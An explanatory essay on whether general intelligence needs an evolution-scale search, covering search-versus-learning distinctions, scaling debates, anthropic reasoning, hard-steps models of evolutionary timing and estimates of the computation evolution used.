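# Whether There Is a Shortcut to General Intelligence, and What That Means for AI Timelines

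## What a shortcut to general intelligence would be

General intelligence is the capacity to learn and act well across many kinds of task rather than just one. Natural selection is the only process known to have produced it. It took less than a billion years to get from the first nervous systems, which were simple nets of nerve cells, to the human brain. It worked without foresight, as genes varied at random and the variants that led to more offspring became more common. Engineers are now trying to produce the same capacity in machines. How hard this is depends on how much of what natural selection did they have to repeat, which nobody knows.

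A shortcut is any route to general intelligence that takes many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) less computation than repeating evolution's search. Human beings are proof that an evolutionary search can work, but Shulman and Bostrom (2012) point out in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that it may not be the only way or the easiest. Engineers don't need to repeat much of what natural selection achieved. Computers run on electricity, for example, so nobody has to reinvent the chemistry by which cells get their energy. How much computation this would save is a guess. Shulman and Bostrom wrote that the savings might be "5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude", which ranges from a factor of a hundred thousand to a factor of ten trillion trillion.

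### Search and learning

Robust general intelligence is the ability to learn and act competently and reliably across a wide range of unfamiliar tasks, without special preparation for each one. A system is not robust if it does well on problems like those it has practised but fails when the details change.

Much of the literature uses the terms "human-level AI" or "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) instead, and their meanings differ a little. Shulman and Bostrom mean systems that match or exceed people in virtually all domains of interest. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, an essay on how suddenly advanced AI might arrive, emphasizes learning. He observes that a person given a new kind of remote-controlled robot will work out how to steer it within a few hours, without having been bred for the task. In principle, a machine could match people in most existing occupations after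 a huge amount of preparation for each and still be poor at learning anything new, so a route to one kind of system need not be a route to the other.

A child learning draughts illustrates two processes that are central to the debate. She loses a few dozen games, takes some advice, and within months plays respectably. The change in her brain during those months is inner learning, in which an existing learning system picks up something new. Outer search is the process that finds a learning system in the first place. In her case it was natural selection, which shaped the genes that build such brains before anyone played draughts. In AI, researchers do most of the outer search by inventing and testing learning methods, and inner learning happens when a computer runs one of those methods on data.

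The line between the two processes is less clear in machines. Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, gives the example of people writing a learning algorithm that repeatedly adjusts a Pac-Man-playing program until it plays well. One can compare the learning algorithm to evolution and the finished player to the brain. Byrnes prefers to compare the programmers' code to the genome, the training run to a lifetime's learning, and the finished player to an adult. In this comparison, engineers take the role of natural selection.

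A training run that uses far more games than any child could play looks inefficient if we treat it as an education, but very efficient if we treat it as evolution. Large language models, the systems trained on huge quantities of text that underlie today's chatbots, are even harder to classify because they can, to some extent, learn new things from the text they are given without further training. To that extent, their training has produced a learner, as outer search does. Byrnes acknowledged this for GPT-3, a 2020 language model, but doubted that this sort of learning would be enough by itself.

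The common unit for comparing such processes is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. FLOP/s is the number of FLOP performed per second. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s performs 10^20 FLOP in about 28 hours. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model.

### Two costs

People who discuss how much intelligence "costs" often confuse the resources needed to find a design with those needed to run it, where running includes both training and later use.

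A thief who doesn't know a safe's four-digit combination may have to try up to ten thousand numbers, but someone who knows it can open the safe in a few seconds. The combination is hard to find but quick to use. For the problem of finding the shortest round trip through 25 towns, a method is easy to find but slow to run. Anybody can think of measuring every possible route and keeping the shortest, but there are about 3 × 10^23 routes, and a computer checking a billion of them a second would need about ten million years.

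Both patterns turn up in AI. Byrnes argued in 2021 that learning algorithms rest on a few simple principles, such as that things seen once are likely to turn up again, and that people can write the algorithms down quite briefly. But running one may occupy a supercomputer for weeks. His later essay describes a case like the safe, although he compares it to mathematics, where many proofs look elegant in hindsight but took a great deal of work to discover.

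When the outer search proceeds by trial, the two costs multiply:

finding cost ≈ number of designs tried × cost of testing one design

Suppose that testing a candidate takes 10^20 FLOP and that the search needs a million candidates (both figures are invented for illustration). The search then takes 10^26 FLOP, but training the winner again takes only a millionth of that. Shulman and Bostrom note that testing typically uses the most computation in an evolutionary algorithm, a program that breeds and selects variants of other programs. Testing a learning system takes especially long because a design can be judged only after it has developed and learned something. A searcher can reduce the total computation by trying fewer designs or by finding a quicker test. Testing an artificial creature's competence may take far fewer operations than simulating its brain for a whole lifetime.

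Working out a design by thinking takes years of research, and there is no agreed way to convert those years into FLOP. Calling a design "cheap" can therefore mean that it needs little computation to run or that people will find it soon, but the first does not imply the second.

Byrnes adds that how a design is found may affect how much computation it needs to run. Suppose a network needs to sort a list internally. A programmer who knew this would call an ordinary sorting routine, which suits the chip. An automated search confined to neural networks has to build a sorter out of matrix multiplications, the operation that makes up most of such networks, and the result will be far slower. He expects a design that nobody understands to be slower for this kind of reason, possibly by several orders of magnitude, in addition to the computation needed for the search. The argument is strongest if,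 as he thinks, general intelligence needs several parts that do different kinds of calculation. If one uniform operation is enough, the slowdown may be small.

### Three positions

On the most demanding view, something like evolutionary search is unavoidable because the design of a general learner is too intricate for people to work out. An automated process would have to find it by trying an enormous number of variants. If that number is comparable to the number natural selection tried, the process is an evolutionary-scale search.

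Byrnes, who opposes this view, gives the clearest account of it in a 2021 essay. He breaks it into three claims. The first is that people will write an outer process that searches for an inner one. The second is that the outer process will do the real design work, so the programmers won't be able to say how the result works. The third is that the inner process, once found, will keep learning after the search is switched off, as a person does. Byrnes names *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper on trained systems that come to run their own searches, as perhaps the most explicit discussion of the analogy behind this view.

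The main support for the view is our ignorance about which features of natural evolution mattered. An engineer who saves computation by simplifying the simulated world, or by reducing the competition in it, may remove whatever drove intelligence upward. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a sceptic who insists on a virtual world closely resembling the one in which our ancestors lived, which would require enormously more computation. They think this is unlikely to be necessary, and expect a world designed to reward abstract reasoning to work better than a copy of nature. If they are right, even an evolutionary search might be a shortcut, because it could skip most of what natural evolution did.

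Byrnes objects that one test could take weeks or months if every candidate must build up its understanding of the world from nothing. Rather than wait for the next automatic adjustment, programmers would look at what went wrong and change the design themselves. Slow tests also give the search little information. Thirty results of "better" or "worse" can single out at most one design among 2^30, about a billion, which is enough to tune a handful of settings but far too little to invent an unfamiliar learning algorithm. The objection weakens if quick tests can stand in for slow ones, or if the search can carry over what earlier candidates learned.

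Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, holds that known methods are enough to reach general intelligence if they are scaled up and improved step by step. Scaling means training larger models on more data with more computation. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded, now shows a pattern familiar from pre-training, the phase in which a language model learns to predict text. He said that results on mathematics contests improve in a log-linear way with the length of training, and that Anthropic sees the same on a wide variety of other tasks. "Log-linear" means that each tenfold increase in training adds about the same amount to the score, so each further gain of that size takes ten times as much training as the last unless the methods improve.

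According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, Amodei's basic picture has not changed since 2017. His ingredients are computation, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that scales, and two technical factors related to keeping the computation stable, but no undiscovered principle of intelligence.

Amodei's position also relies on a shortcut, though a smaller one than the claim that general intelligence needs much less computation than he expects. Shulman and Bostrom judged that a straightforward simulation of all the nervous systems in evolutionary history would remain out of reach even after another century of growth in computing power at the usual rate. Anyone who expects robust general intelligence from data centres within a few decades is therefore assuming that it takes vastly less computation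 than simulating evolution would, even if the data centres are very large.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes claims that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", a learning algorithm that nobody has yet discovered and that language models lack. He thinks their developers make up for its absence with vast amounts of computation and engineering. Once somebody finds the algorithm, he expects it to learn almost anything a person can, starting from scratch and using far less training compute than language models need. His main evidence is the human brain.

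One objection is that with so much money at stake, somebody would already have found a shortcut. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in fields with large profits, but he offers a few exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases. He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. When he wrote, a million-dollar prize had long failed to produce a proof, but that alone did not show that any proof must be long and complicated. He also thinks that getting from the new method's first impressive results to superhuman ability would take very little further research. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *Foom & Doom 1* disagreed, arguing that the core may be simple but the algorithms people need may still take a long time to arrive.

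Patel put a version of the case for a hidden core to Amodei, tentatively attributing it to Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. On this view, a system with the true core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and computation, or custom training environments. According to the commentary, Amodei found the puzzle interesting but probably unimportant, since language models begin as blank slates in ways that people do not. If so, part of their training has to supply what a child inherits, and it is unfair to compare them with a child who learns draughts in a few dozen games. For Byrnes, training corresponds to a lifetime's learning, so he cannot explain the models' need for so much data in this way.

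People can doubt that scaling is enough without sharing Byrnes's view that an algorithm could do without big computers. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes Yann LeCun, formerly of the technology company Meta, as saying that the field will not reach human-level AI "just by scaling LLMs" (large language models). It also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the AI company OpenAI, who thinks the field is returning to an age of research, "just with big computers", so the new ideas he expects would still need them.

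### Why the answer bears on dates

Forecasters can compare a requirement for computation with a trend. Shulman and Bostrom suggest counting how many doublings of computing performance separate present machines from the required amount, and forecasting models do something similar in more detail. If a design needs a thousand times more computation than the largest training run so far, and the largest runs grow tenfold every two years, the wait is six years. These figures may be badly wrong, but forecasters can measure and correct them. They have no comparable way to measure the distance to a missing insight, because counting researchers and budgets does not reveal whether the decisive idea is one year away or fifty. Once someone finds the idea, there might not be another long wait for enough computation. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that earlier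 methods lacked powerful enough computers for most of their history, whereas a laboratory that committed to a new method in 2030 could quickly give it enough computation to train models the size of a human brain. A forecaster who takes an undiscovered algorithm seriously therefore has to assign some probability to next year and some to dates well after those the computing trend alone would suggest.

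## What the history of life shows about how hard intelligence is to evolve

Natural selection produced minds without foresight, so engineers, who can plan, should be able to do the same. The roboticist Hans Moravec was making this argument by 1976. He compared it to the time before the aeroplane, when birds, bats and insects showed that something heavier than air could fly. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers argued more formally that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, and that if evolution can do that, people can probably produce it in machines before long.

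Shulman and Bostrom separate two arguments that this reasoning runs together. The argument from problem difficulty goes as follows:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then doing so is not hard for evolution.
3. If it is not hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

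Shulman and Bostrom accept the first premise and are willing to grant the last. The inference from what evolution did to what engineers can do depends on how good researchers are at finding clever methods, and the history of life contains no evidence about that. Someone with enough confidence in researchers wouldn't need the argument, because they would expect engineers to solve even problems that are extremely hard for evolution.

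The argument from evolutionary algorithms relies on fast computers instead. It also assumes that intelligence was not hard to evolve. Its other premise is that computers will soon be able to run as much selection as natural evolution did, within a human timescale. That much selection should then produce similar results. Shulman and Bostrom judge a straightforward simulation to be far out of reach, so the argument only works if programmers can skip most of the computation.

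Both arguments fail if intelligence evolved on Earth only by luck. Someone rerunning evolution on a computer might then have to simulate an enormous number of planets before one produced anything intelligent.

### The selection effect

In the slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman compares intelligence with sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would expect to live on a planet without it, so its presence in some animals suggests that it isn't. We can't reason the same way about intelligence, because anyone who wonders how hard it is to evolve must live on a planet where it did, even if almost no other planet is like that. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain outcomes produce observers.

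Shulman and Bostrom describe two extreme possibilities. Under Non-hard Intelligence, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to brains like ours, and most planets with life end up with human-level intelligence. Under Hard Intelligence, workable designs are rare, no smooth path leads to them, and only one in 10^1000 planets with life produces human-level intelligence. In either case, every civilization would find that it had intelligent ancestors.

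Philosophers draw different conclusions from this because they disagree about how to reason from the fact that one exists. Shulman and Bostrom explain the dispute with a thought experiment called God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, and if tails, a thousand. Each person has a separate numbered room and can't communicate with the others. You know these rules, and then you learn that your room number is between 1 and 10. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

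Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random member of your reference class, a chosen set of observers such as all humans or all intelligent beings. Before you learn your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, only 1 percent of people are. You are 100 times as likely to be in one of those rooms under heads, so learning that you are in one raises the probability of heads to 100/101, or about 99 percent.

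Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your own existence is also evidence for hypotheses under which more observers exist. Before learning your room number, you would think tails 100 times as likely as heads, because tails would put 100 times as many people in your situation. The low room number is 100 times as likely under heads, so the two factors cancel and leave you with even odds.

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), with a reference class of evolved intelligent beings, the fact that we evolved is not evidence about whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve. In either case, all such beings come from planets where intelligence evolved. But SSA still allows inferences about traits that intelligence doesn't need. If we initially think it equally likely that echolocation is present on 1 percent of planets like ours or on all of them, finding it here makes the second possibility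 100 times as likely as the first.

SIA, by contrast, strongly favors Non-hard Intelligence, which predicts 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us. This multiplies the odds of Non-hard Intelligence relative to Hard Intelligence by 10^1000. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that a person who accepts SIA should bet ten billion dollars against one cent that intelligence is not hard, even if the rest of the evidence made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times as probable.

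The self-indication assumption (SIA) initially seems to favour a middle level of difficulty, at which intelligence takes several billion years to evolve but does so fairly reliably. It does not favour the easiest case because, if intelligence evolved quickly everywhere, few civilizations would find themselves on a planet as old as ours, and aliens might have colonized Earth before humans appeared.

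Some people distrust SIA because it gives a strong answer almost regardless of what biologists discover. It also has strange consequences elsewhere. Under SIA, anyone who assigns any positive probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like themselves must be certain that they live in one. Shulman writes in his slides that accepting SIA takes "much counterintuitive bullet-biting". People who reject it need biological evidence that remains informative despite the selection effect.

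### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently evolve a similar trait, provides some of that evidence. The selection effect guarantees that every innovation needed for human intelligence appeared at least once among our ancestors, but not that any of them also appeared in another lineage.

According to Shulman and Bostrom, the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny wormlike animal with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles have, and they can remember, signal visually and use tools. Our last common ancestor with crows and ravens lived about 300 million years ago. Without training, a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose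 last common ancestor with us lived about 100 million years ago, use tools and can recognize themselves in a mirror.

It seems unlikely that memory, flexible learning or tool use was the great obstacle to intelligence, since evolution reached such abilities several times from very simple beginnings. This evidence is weaker if these animals' brains work in a way that cannot be extended to human-level thought. Shulman and Bostrom compare this to chess programs, which beat people at chess but are little use for anything else.

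The lineages also inherited some of the same features from their common ancestor. Eyes evolved in many animal groups, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, which their common ancestor already had. Similarly, the common ancestor of humans and octopuses may have had some obscure feature that later made large brains possible. Nervous systems like ours evolved only once, so the selection effect could hide any amount of luck in their origin.

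The absence of human-level intelligence in other lineages is only weak evidence that the last stage of its evolution is hard, because the first species to get there may prevent others from following. Humans have caused many extinctions and occupy the niche of dominant tool-user. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) suggest that humanlike intelligence may have evolved several times among our extinct relatives, and that our own species may have driven the rest out. They also point out that anthropologists have trouble finding a single uniquely human trait that would explain our exceptional ability to build technology.

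Shulman's slides list three remaining explanations. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve from a wormlike ancestor. There may be one very hard step between clever animals and people. Or that ancestor's nervous system may have been unusually easy to build on, in which case octopuses, crows and humans all benefited from the same luck. The last possibility would be a problem for engineers, because the difficult part would lie in the basic design of the brain rather than in what separates us from crows.

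### What the timing suggests

Humans evolved late in the period during which Earth can support complex life. The planet is about 4.5 billion years old, and the brightening Sun will probably make it uninhabitable in about a billion years. Watson (2008) observes that, even with only one example, our late arrival suggests that intelligence is relatively unlikely to evolve, whereas an early arrival would have suggested the opposite.

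In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter argued that evolution typically needs far longer than the lifetime of a star to produce a civilization. The two times have no obvious connection, so it would be a coincidence if they were about the same length. If evolution typically needed far less time, we should have appeared much earlier. If it needs far more, most planets' stars would burn out before intelligence appeared, and the few civilizations that did arise would tend to arise late.

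In Carter's model, intelligence depends on a series of "hard steps", innovations that must happen in order and would each take longer on average than the planet's whole habitable period. Hanson's *Must Early Life Be Easy?* (1998) showed that when all the steps do happen within that period, they take similar amounts of time, however hard each one is.

He illustrates this with someone who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. We hear only about the rare attempts in which all five open within the hour. In one such attempt, the times from shortest to longest might be 0.005, 0.087, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. The two easy locks are still recognizable, but nobody could tell which of the other three was the 100-hour lock. Even a lock that would normally take a million years would take 0.2 or 0.3 hours on average in the successful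 attempts.

A short calculation shows why. The chance that a rare event happens within time *t* is about *t/a*, where *a* is the average wait. If *n* rare events must happen in order, the chance that they have all happened by time *t* is about

tⁿ / (n! × a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ)

We are considering only planets where all of them happen within the habitable period *T*, so we divide by the same expression with *T* in place of *t*. The average waits cancel:

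P(finished by t, given that they finish by T) = (t/T)ⁿ

Each hard step takes T/(n + 1) on average, and the time left over at the end has the same average length. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) notes that the same mathematics applies to cancer, which typically requires six or seven unlikely mutations, and that researchers have confirmed the predicted pattern in its timing.

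With 4.5 billion years behind us and 1.1 billion left, *t* is 4.5 and *T* is 5.6. The formula then gives these results:

| Number of hard steps | Chance of finishing as early as we did | Average length of a step, in billions of years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 1.1 |
| 7 | 0.22 | 0.7 |
| 12 | 0.07 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 0.0000000003 | 0.06 |

For seven steps, the calculation gives (4.5/5.6)⁷, or about 0.22, close to Hanson's 21 percent. Seven is possible but somewhat unlikely, and hundreds are out of the question if the model is right. Carter first proposed only one or two, because he thought Earth would remain habitable for billions of years longer. He revised the number in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). His six steps are the origin of life, photosynthetic bacteria, cells with nuclei, sexual reproduction, large animals and human beings.

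The same reasoning limits how many hard steps could have occurred since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees about 6 million years ago. One is plausible, because civilization might follow soon after the final step. But if there were seven steps in total and the last was recent, the other six would be scattered at random over 4.5 billion years. The chance that any of them fell within the last 6 million years is about 6 × 6/4,500, or 0.8 percent. So if Carter's model is right, ordinary natural selection must have produced nearly all the differences between chimpanzees and people without extraordinary luck.

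### Were there any hard steps?

*The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) uses the dates of four transitions to estimate how long each would normally take: the origin of life, cells with nuclei, sexual reproduction, and intelligence with language. It first assumes that every order of magnitude of waiting time is equally likely, across a very wide range. Given the dates, it finds that the expected waits probably exceed Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. It gives a substantial probability that fewer than one habitable planet in 10^24 produces intelligent life.

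This result depends heavily on the starting assumptions. As the assumed waits get longer, the probability of the observed dates levels off instead of falling to zero, for the same reason that the waits cancelled in the formula above. The dates therefore can't rule out a wait, however long, and a researcher who considers enormous waits plausible beforehand will still consider them plausible after seeing the dates. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give a reason to think such waits are possible. If a transition requires one exact combination of *N* two-way choices, the chance of hitting it at random is one in 2^N. Human language might have needed such a combination of genetic variants, each useless alone, although other researchers think that language evolved gradually, as the eye did.

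They acknowledge that another explanation for the long gaps between transitions could overturn their conclusion. In a 2025 *Science Advances* paper, Mills and colleagues propose that there may have been no hard steps, and that the transitions happened late because the planet first had to change in ways that made them possible.

Their main example is oxygen. People need an atmosphere with more than half of today's oxygen, and Earth did not reliably have that much until about 400 million years ago, when 91 percent of its history had passed. Cells with nuclei need much less, but even they probably had to wait until oxygen first built up, about 2.2 billion years ago. If each innovation followed fairly soon after conditions allowed it, humans evolved late because Earth took so long to become suitable for them.

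Mills and colleagues also question whether the supposed hard steps happened only once. The first organisms to make an innovation may have taken the available space and kept later ones out. Other lineages may have made the same innovation and died out without leaving recognizable fossils. Biologists long thought that complex cells had only once turned a captured photosynthetic bacterium into a permanent part of themselves, an event that gave rise to algae and plants. Then they realized that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something very similar about 100 million years ago. Only three such species are known, and we probably wouldn't know about them if they had lived and died out a billion years ago.

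The researchers don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, but they suggest testing it by looking at the atmospheres of other planets. If their alternative is right, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. The alternative also requires oxygen to build up fairly reliably once photosynthesis exists. If the buildup on Earth was a fluke, the evolution of intelligence would still have depended on luck, but in geology instead of biology.

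Hanson replied in a blog post, *Life Without Hard Steps?*, which he updated in February 2025. He grants that any one step might have been delayed until conditions were right, but objects that Mills and colleagues do not explain why the major transitions are spaced fairly evenly, with gaps similar in length to the time Earth has left. The hard-steps model predicts this spacing, which otherwise looks like a coincidence. He says they also do not explain why we see no aliens. He estimates that civilizations which spread visibly through space arise only about once per million galaxies, so something must make them rare.

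The spacing is weaker evidence than Hanson suggests. Mills and colleagues calculate that their five candidate steps are 0.84 billion years apart on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.4 billion, and they accept that this fits the hard-steps model. But the model predicts equal gaps only on average. With five steps, the standard deviation should be about 85 percent of the mean, so the real gaps are more regular than the model predicts. Some researchers also use even spacing to decide which events count as hard steps, so it is less surprising that the events they choose are evenly spaced. The absence of visible aliens could be due to something that stops civilizations from spreading after intelligence evolves, in which case it has no bearing on how hard intelligence is to evolve.

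The two models can be combined. Hanson notes that if some of the time was spent waiting for suitable conditions, Carter's formula still applies to the rest. If humanlike animals became possible 0.4 billion years ago and will remain possible for another billion, we appeared 29 percent of the way through the available time. The chance of appearing that early is 0.29 with one hard step in that period, but only about 0.02 with three. So if Mills and colleagues are right about oxygen, the timing is even less compatible with a long series of lucky accidents in the later evolution of the brain.

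Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) conjecture in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* that there were two truly hard steps, the genetic code and symbolic language. They argue that a code and its interpreter are useless without each other, so the two have to become established together and remain stable while evolution continues around them. The problem is worse in living cells because the genes also specify the machinery that reads them. Their analysis does not estimate how often either step should succeed. If they are right about language, it would be an obvious candidate for the one hard step that the timing allows since the split from chimpanzees.

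### What carries over to engineering

Intelligent life could be very rare even if artificial intelligence is fairly easy to build. It might be rare because life or cells with nuclei were unlikely to evolve, and AI engineers don't have to repeat either step. The hard steps that matter for AI are those in the evolution of nervous systems. Convergent evolution and evolutionary timing are both evidence against a long series of such steps after the first simple brains, but neither can rule out great luck in the origin of those brains or in one later step.

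A single step could still contain most of the difficulty. *Computation complexity of AGI design* describes a model in which the brain has an easy part, which natural selection improves gradually, and a hard part, which contains most of the design's complexity and appears in one extraordinarily lucky event. Selection then quickly adapts the easy part to work with the hard part. Such a brain would be consistent with the limit of one recent hard step, yet engineers might find the hard part very difficult to discover.

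Engineers also search differently from evolution. In evolution, random changes arise in huge populations over many generations, and a change normally has to be useful straight away to spread. People have far fewer trials, but they can use theory and plan several moves ahead. Shulman's slides list fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission as relatively hard for evolution but relatively easy for a modern civilization. If evolution can reliably produce intelligence, its search sets an upper limit on how hard the problem is, and people should do better than that limit if planning helps. How much planning helps varies by problem, and the fossil record doesn't show how much it helps with intelligence.

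If there was no hard step between chimpanzees and people, AI progress could be abrupt as it nears human level. Shulman suggests that human-level AI might then arrive soon after a machine as capable as a mouse or a chimpanzee, leaving people little warning.

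## How much computation evolution used and how much of it could be skipped

Evolution's search may set an upper limit on how hard it is to build intelligence. Researchers usually measure the size of that search by estimating the FLOP needed to simulate every nervous system that ever lived. Forecasters call this estimate the evolution anchor when they use it as a ceiling on the training compute that advanced AI could need.

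The number of creatures alone is a poor guide to how much computation evolution used. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by Eric Baum that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth. Baum used it to argue that evolution can't have relied on brute force. 10^40 is about 2^133, so even that many blind guesses could settle only about 133 yes-or-no choices, and the human genome has about three billion letters. Selection must have built on partial successes, and the computation this took depends on how much was needed to test each one. Testing a creature's intelligence means letting its nervous system grow and learn, so Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons instead of animals.

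### Counting neurons

About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. Shulman and Bostrom assumed each had 10^5 neurons, as many as a fruit fly, although most of the smaller species may have only a few thousand. That makes 10^24 neurons, which they multiplied by ten to include all other animals, for a total of 10^25. Humans hardly affect this total, because before farming there were fewer than ten million people, with under 10^18 neurons between them.

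The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on the level of detail. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which reproduces a cell's electrical behaviour realistically, takes 1.2 million FLOP/s, and models that divide each cell into compartments take another three or four orders of magnitude more. Models that lump neurons together could take two or three orders of magnitude less than the very simple model, or as little as 1 FLOP/s per neuron.

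Shulman and Bostrom imagined replaying a billion years of evolution in one year, so the computer has to run 10^9 times faster than nature:

10^25 neurons × 10^9 × (1 to 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron) = 10^34 to 10^44 FLOP/s

Their paper gives the range as 10^31 to 10^44. The upper end follows from their inputs, but the lower end should be 10^34. A total of 10^31 would allow each neuron only one operation every thousand seconds. They may have counted the reduction from using models that need less computation twice.

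The correction strengthens the conclusion that such a replay would stay out of reach for a century. The fastest supercomputer at the time ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were improving tenfold every 6.7 years. A century at that pace would add about fifteen orders of magnitude, for a total of about 10^31 FLOP/s. That is just short of the published lower end but a thousand times below the corrected one.

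These figures are rates per second for a replay that lasts one year, or about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the whole replay would take between 3 × 10^41 and 3 × 10^51 FLOP. The entire range comes from uncertainty about how much of the detail inside a neuron matters.

### The figure of 10^41

The best-known estimate comes from Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*. TAI stands for transformative AI, software that changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra dated the first nervous systems to about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds. She then looked for the animals that did most of the computing, and settled on nematodes, a group of tiny worms. Between 10^20 and 10^22 of them are alive at any time. One species has about 7,500 synapses, the connections between neurons, and she assumed that each worm performs about 10^4 FLOP/s. Hence:

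10^16 seconds × 10^21 worms × 10^4 FLOP/s per worm = 10^41 FLOP

Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP/s each would contribute 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, close to the worms' 10^25. But there were far fewer people, or none, for almost all of this period, while the number of tiny animals probably stayed about the same. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 look back at the forecast, gives the total as 10^45, but Cotra's report gives 10^41.

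Cotra's total is close to the bottom of Shulman and Bostrom's corrected range, partly by coincidence. They counted mostly insects and assumed at least one operation per neuron per second, while she counted worms and assumed about one operation per synapse per second. If insect neurons have even a hundred synapses each, applying her method to Shulman and Bostrom's insect count would give 10^26 FLOP/s, ten times her figure for the worms. The choice of which animals to count could therefore, by itself, make the estimate wrong by a factor of ten or more. Cotra's report compares six biological hypotheses about how much compute training would need. She wrote that she had spent the least time thinking about the evolution hypothesis, and she spread its probabilities over many orders of magnitude.

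Performing 10^41 FLOP on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, would take about 170 million years of the world's current energy use. The chip performs roughly 10^15 FLOP/s and uses about a kilowatt of power, including cooling, which works out to 10^12 FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, 10^41 FLOP would take 10^29 joules, and the world uses about 6 × 10^20 joules a year from all sources. Newer chips are several times more efficient but would still need tens of millions of years of world energy use.

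### A check from energy

An estimate based on energy would avoid having to count worms. In a draft report from a 2023 mentorship programme, Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, build on an argument by the researcher Ege Erdil, who treats the Earth as a computer powered by sunlight. Its energy budget is about 4 × 10^24 joules a year. Landauer's principle gives the least energy needed to erase one bit of information:

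E = kT ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and *T* is the temperature in kelvins above absolute zero. At 3 kelvins, about the temperature of outer space, *E* is 3 × 10^-23 joules, so the Earth has enough energy for about 10^47 erasures a year. Erdil then lowers this by about eleven orders of magnitude, because the Earth's surface is a hundred times warmer than outer space, a FLOP needs hundreds of erasures, real systems work far less efficiently than the limit, and evolution used only a small share of the energy. This leaves 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years.

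Ahuja and Schmidt use the efficiency of a human being instead of the theoretical limit. They divide the brain's FLOP/s by its power consumption to get FLOP per joule, then multiply by the energy in the sunlight. In a second version, they divide by the whole body's power consumption instead. They report ceilings of about 6 × 10^40 FLOP for the brain version and 2 × 10^40 for the body version, with best guesses several hundred times lower.

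Both ceilings are just below Cotra's figure, but they don't follow from the method as described. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts gets 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. The Earth's sunlight over a billion years comes to 4 × 10^33 joules, which at that efficiency allows 2 × 10^47 FLOP. The reported ceiling is about three million times lower, so the calculation must include some large further reduction, on which the result depends. At the brain's efficiency, Cotra's 10^41 FLOP would need only one two-millionth of the sunlight, so that total is physically possible, as is one a thousand times larger.

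### What the estimates leave out

Animals' neurons respond to what happens around them. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that a replay of evolution would therefore have to simulate the surroundings as well as the brains, just as someone training a program to play Go has to keep track of the board. He did not know how much computation simulating the surroundings would add, but thought it could be many orders of magnitude.

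Ahuja and Schmidt estimated the computation needed to run two worlds he mentions for a billion years. The hardware for the video game Minecraft would use about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and a computer that simulates the Earth's atmosphere would use about 4 × 10^29. Both are negligible compared with 10^41, but neither world could hold 10^21 worms. If simulating the environment took as much computation as simulating the nervous systems, 10^4 FLOP/s would be available for each worm's soil, food and predators. If each worm's environment needed 10^12 FLOP/s instead, about what a good graphics card provides, the total would rise to 10^49 FLOP. A blogger known as Meandering Moose estimated that simulating every atom, at one FLOP per atom per second, would take 10^60 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt think that rate per atom is probably much too low.

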